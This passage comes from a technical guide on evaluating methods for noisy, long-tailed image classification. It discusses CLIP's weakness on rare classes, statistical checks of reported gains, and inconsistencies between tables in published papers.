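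The thesis *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) goes further and argues that results from fine-tuned CLIP do not show meaningful progress on long-tailed learning, because CLIP has already seen many examples of the tail classes. This is a fair objection to judging a rebalancing method by such results, but it matters less to someone who needs a working classifier for classes that are rare in their dataset but common on the web. The thesis also describes CLIP's training data as balanced, which the MetaCLIP counts and the low accuracy on rare concepts contradict.

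Udandarao and colleagues built a test set of rare concepts, *Let It Wag!*, from the 290 least frequent in their counts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It has about 130,000 web images with hand-checked labels, and the same number of images for each concept. In 2024, they tested 40 CLIP models on it. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, and the gap was smaller for larger models. The table shows newer figures from Liang and colleagues, all for models of the same size and without further training.

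| Model | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 68.3 | 37.9 | 30.4 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-400M | 67.1 | 39.1 | 28.0 |
| MetaCLIP | 70.8 | 46.5 | 24.3 |
| Rebalanced clusters, on a filtered dataset | 72.6 | 52.0 | 20.6 |

The best of these models still fails on nearly half of the rare images. Rebalancing the pretraining data narrowed the gap and cut the training cost to about 3% of the other models' cost.

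Neither CARE nor text guidance has been tested on classes chosen for being rare on the web. Both depend on CLIP's class-name predictions, which would be wrong more than 90% of the time for a class such as the night snake. CARE would change a label only if the fine-tuned classifier agreed, but that classifier also starts from CLIP's image features.

CLIP can be inaccurate on specialised subjects even when the classes are not especially rare. In *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP without further training reached 90.3% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, but 51.8% on bird species and 17.6% on aircraft models. Its accuracy also depends on context. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), CLIP was more accurate on pairs of concepts that appear together in LAION-400M more often than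 chance would predict. A tractor on a city street may therefore be hard for CLIP even though tractors and streets are both common.

Parashar and colleagues improved the starting model for rare classes in two ways. The simpler one was to replace each class name with its most frequent synonym in LAION's captions, which raised average accuracy on the rare classes of the nine test sets from 52.5% to 56.9%. They also trained a small classifier on 500 LAION images per class, which they found by searching the captions for all the synonyms. This raised accuracy from 52.5% to 56.0% on the rare classes and from 65.7% to 72.5% on the others. This method needs enough matching images in LAION, and for some kinds of land in the satellite test set they found at most one.

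The other way is to start from a model trained for the dataset's subject. *BioCAP* (2025) presents a species-identification model trained with artificial captions describing each organism's appearance. It was more accurate than CLIP on the 5% of species with the fewest training images, and on a set of rare species absent from its training data.

Before relying on any of these models, a collector can run it on the hand-checked images of each tail class from the audit. The model's predictions are a useful check on the labels of any class where it classifies most of these images correctly. For the other classes, the given labels are probably more reliable than the predictions, and a person should review any changes the model suggests.

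## Checking whether a remedy helped the tail classes

If a paper reports that a new method raised accuracy on a noisy, long-tailed dataset by two points, a reader deciding whether to use it can check the claim in the order below. The test images come first because a bad test set makes every later check pointless.

### The test images

The test set needs correct labels and the same number of images in every class. Clothing1M's test set has uneven class sizes, and Li and colleagues, who proposed CARE, point out that some classes are rare in it but have many training images. Averaging the per-class accuracies corrects for the uneven sizes, but accuracy on those classes still doesn't measure how well a model learns from few images.

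The test images should also come from a different source than the training images. If both sets come from the same search results, they can contain near-copies of the same pictures, and a network that memorised a training picture will classify its copy correctly. Tail classes are most at risk, since a single series of photographs could supply most of a class. A reviewer can check for near-copies by finding the most similar training image for each test image and looking through the closest pairs.

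Even when no test image is a copy of a training image, images from one search share a typical look, so it is useful to test on images from a second source as well. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed SSBL, trained on the first 50 WebVision classes at an imbalance ratio of 100. Their two-network version beat DivideMix with logit adjustment by 1.4 points on WebVision's validation images but by only 0.2 points on ImageNet's.

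### Chance

A test set is a sample, so an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ test images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

WebVision and ImageNet-NLT both have 50 validation images per class. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 7 points for one class and 1.7 points for a group of 17 classes (about a third of the 50 WebVision classes). A tail class can therefore appear to gain 10 points by chance.

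Testing two methods on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because only the images on which they disagree affect the result. If the new method alone is right on $b$ of $n$ images and the old method alone is right on $c$, the accuracy gain is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. With 850 images, $b=60$ and $c=40$, the gain is 2.4 percentage points and the standard error is 1.2, which is borderline evidence of an improvement.

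This covers only the choice of test images. Results also vary with the network's starting values, the order of the training images and, in controlled versions, which labels are flipped and which images are deleted. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) repeats every experiment with three random seeds. If runs of the same method differ by a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs of each method give a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference. Because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, the gain must exceed about 2.3 points to pass the usual 95% test.

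Many published gains are small. CARE gained 0.2 to 1.1 points on real label errors, and Li and colleagues report one figure per setting with no measure of spread. On the WebVision classes, 0.2 points is about five more correct images out of 2,500. CARE's consistency is more convincing than any single gain, since it was ahead in nine of the ten CIFAR-100 settings in their main table.

### Groups and worst classes

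Overall accuracy can hide opposite changes in head and tail classes. Li and colleagues trained CARE with the plain loss and with logit adjustment on Mini-ImageNet, at an imbalance ratio of 10 and with 40% web errors. Overall accuracy was 84.6% with the plain loss and 84.4% with logit adjustment, but logit adjustment raised tail accuracy from 81.2% to 85.2% and lowered head accuracy from 87.3% to 81.7%.

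Tail accuracy can also rise only because the network predicts tail classes more often. Suppose a tail class has 50 test images, and a remedy raises the number the network recognises from 10 to 20. If the number of images from other classes that the network wrongly puts in that class rises from 10 to 110, the class's precision falls from 50% to 15%. The F1 score, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and per-class accuracy $R$, falls from 0.29 to 0.22.

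Macro F1, the average of the F1 score over all classes, is therefore useful to report alongside accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% label noise, CARE raised both macro F1 and accuracy by 1.4 points, so over-predicting the tail does not explain its accuracy gain.

Reviewers should also ask for the accuracy of the worst classes, but chance affects which classes those are. If 17 classes all have a true accuracy of 50% and 50 test images each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be around 37%. That class would probably score higher on new test images even without a remedy. One way to avoid this problem is to pick the worst classes using half of the test images and measure the change on the other half.

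### The training epoch

The table gives the best and final test accuracies that Wei and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise.

| Method | Ratio 10, best | Ratio 10, last | Ratio 100, best | Ratio 100, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 78.9 | 74.5 | 59.6 | 32.7 |
| RoLT+ | 80.0 | 74.7 | 65.6 | 54.1 |

At an imbalance ratio of 100, DivideMix loses 27 points between its best epoch and its last. RoLT+ leads it by 6 points at the best epoch and by 21 at the last, so the size of the improvement depends on which epoch is compared.

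Choosing settings by their best-epoch accuracy can also favour the wrong ones. One exponent in SSBL's balanced loss controls how far the loss relaxes its pressure on tail classes. On CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 100 and 50% noise, Zhang and colleagues found that raising this exponent from 1 to 3 improved the best accuracy from 72.4% to 73.2% but lowered the final accuracy from 68.4% to 60.2%.

Finding the best epoch takes correctly labelled images, so *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* adds a third figure, the test accuracy at the epoch that scores highest on a validation set with noisy labels. If this figure is much lower than the best test accuracy, noisy labels are a poor guide to when to stop training.

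Accuracy on a noisy validation set drawn from long-tailed data mostly reflects the head classes. In CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the smallest class has 50 of about 12,400 images, or 0.4%. Averaging accuracy over classes gives this class equal weight, but its score then depends on a handful of labels that may be wrong.

*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) gives a more favourable result for noisy validation data. On CIFAR-10, a noisy set guided label correction about as well as 1,500 to 3,000 clean images did. That experiment tested label correction rather than the choice of epoch, and a tail with mostly wrong labels would be a harder case. It is safer to compare the final epochs of a fixed schedule, or to choose the epoch using hand-checked images outside the test set.

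### Figures from different papers

Comparison tables often combine results from several research groups. The table below traces two methods on Food-101N through three papers.

| Method | Paper | Ratio 20 | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | Yi and colleagues | 69.5 | 57.2 | 42.8 |
| DivideMix | Zhang and colleagues | 64.0 | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| DivideMix | Li and colleagues | 64.0 | 54.7 | 52.6 |
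| H2E | All three papers | 70.4 | 63.7 | 58.7 |

H2E's figures agree because they come from a single set of runs by Yi and colleagues, who proposed H2E. Zhang and colleagues state that they copied those figures. The DivideMix figures come from two sets of runs. Zhang and colleagues evidently ran DivideMix themselves, and the figures in the CARE paper match theirs after rounding.

The later tables therefore compare one group's H2E results with another group's DivideMix results. At a ratio of 100, H2E leads by 15.9 points in the original paper and by 6.1 points in the later ones. At a ratio of 20, it leads by 0.9 points in the original and by 6.3 points in the later ones.

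Differences in the training set-ups may explain the gap. Both groups trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 200 epochs, but Yi and colleagues used batches of 512 images and Zhang and colleagues used batches of 32. The learning rates and schedules also differed, and each group made its own reduced version of Food-101N. A generally better set-up cannot fully explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues got lower accuracy at ratios of 20 and 50 and higher accuracy only at 100. Running both set-ups on the same images would show whether they caused the gap.

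Some errors are visible within a single table. The CARE paper reports 31.5% for plain training on Mini-ImageNet at imbalance ratios of both 10 and 100, while the eight other methods trained without CLIP all lose between 7 and 14 points when the ratio rises from 10 to 100. Hong and colleagues also measured 31.5% at a ratio of 10, so the figure at 100 is more likely to be the mistake. Four of the eight methods score below 31.5% at a ratio of 100, so they appear to be worse than no remedy.

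The same paper reports two accuracies for CARE on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% label noise in proportion to class size. The main table lists 81.9%, but a comparison with IBC, a 2025 method, lists 76.7%. The main table also lists 76.7% for CARE at a ratio of 100 and 50% noise, so that number may have been copied from there by mistake. CARE's stated lead of 6.5 points over IBC is therefore unreliable.

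Group scores can also be checked against overall accuracy, which on a balanced test set is their weighted average and so cannot exceed the highest of them. In the DULL paper, Chen and colleagues list 38.8%, 35.3% and 24.2% for the three groups under RoLT with deferred reweighting, but 39.2% overall. The overall figure matches the one in their main results table, so the group scores probably come from a different run or epoch.

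Their figures for plain training and RoLT also conflict, though less obviously. Plain training leads by 9.5, 9.2 and 8.1 points in the three groups, so its overall lead must be between 8.1 and 9.5 points, but the overall lead in the table is only 3.3. Until someone reconciles the group and overall figures, the group scores are weak evidence that DULL helps tail classes.

### Benchmarks that re-run many methods

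A study that runs all methods itself under one protocol avoids the problem of mixed sources. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares ways of finding wrong labels in image and tabular data. Every detector must flag a share of the training set equal to the noise rate, so none can gain an advantage by flagging more. For tail classes, a reviewer could apply this rule to each class separately, using its noise rate from an audit.

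*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models with standard noisy-label methods on data with artificial, human and real-world errors. It freezes each model and tests how well its scores also separate the known classes from images of anything else. It uses none of these outside images for training, tuning or choosing the epoch. This is a useful extra check for a classifier that will process web images, since a normal test set contains only the known classes.

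These benchmarks focus on label noise. Most comparisons of remedies that also target long-tailed class sizes come from papers proposing their own method, so the group that re-ran the rival methods had an interest in the result. Such re-runs are still informative when a method does much worse than in its original paper. Li and colleagues combined CLIP with robust logit adjustment, a method by Chen, Du and colleagues that updates class frequencies during training. The combination reached 77.2% on Food-101N at a ratio of 100, while CLIP with ordinary logit adjustment reached 83.7%. This would be stronger evidence against the method if its original developers had tuned the combination.

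### Equal conditions

A training run that tests a remedy should differ from its baseline run only in the remedy. The table shows how much accuracy changes, in percent, when a single training condition changes and the method stays the same. All results are at an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Condition changed | Method and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 to PreAct ResNet-18 | ECBS, CIFAR-100, 50% noise | 35.5 | 39.1 |
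| 100 to 200 training epochs | H2E, 50 WebVision classes | 52.0 | 64.6 |
| RandAugment added | SSBL, Food-101N | 61.6 | 64.6 |
| One network to the average of two | SSBL, Food-101N | 61.6 | 63.7 |

The first row comes from the CARE paper and the others from Zhang and colleagues. Training length has the largest effect. On the WebVision classes, SSBL beat H2E by 11.8 points when both trained for 100 epochs, but by only 2.0 at 200 epochs.

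The remedy and the baseline should also get the same amount of data, so if the remedy uses extra web images or hand-checked labels, the baseline should get them too.

The hardest baseline to beat is plain fine-tuning of a pretrained model, with and without logit adjustment. On Mini-ImageNet with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 40% web errors, the best method without CLIP in the CARE paper reached 37.1% accuracy. Fine-tuned CLIP reached 80.5% with the plain loss, 80.8% with logit adjustment and 81.9% with CARE added. A new method that beats only networks trained from scratch is of little use to someone who can fine-tune CLIP, unless the tail classes are also rare in CLIP's training data.

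### The cost of checking the tail by hand

An evaluation should also compare the remedy with a few hours of checking tail-class labels by hand. Yi and colleagues list 63,460 images for Food101-NLT, which implies a largest class of about 2,000 images if they describe the version with an imbalance ratio of 20. With the same largest class and a ratio of 100, 36 of the 101 classes would have fewer than 100 images each, about 1,800 in total.

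Having three people judge each of the 1,800 images would take about five hours of work in total at the speed of the volunteers in the face study by Wang and colleagues, though dishes may take longer to judge than faces. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, about 1,400 correctly labeled images would remain. The collector could instead spend the same money on downloading and checking more candidate images for these classes.

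The comparison is between the new method on the original labels and logit adjustment on the checked labels, with class sizes recounted after the check. Checking the small classes does not recover tail images that carry a head label, so a method that finds those images could still do better. If the two perform equally well, checking is the better choice because the corrected labels can be reused for the next model.
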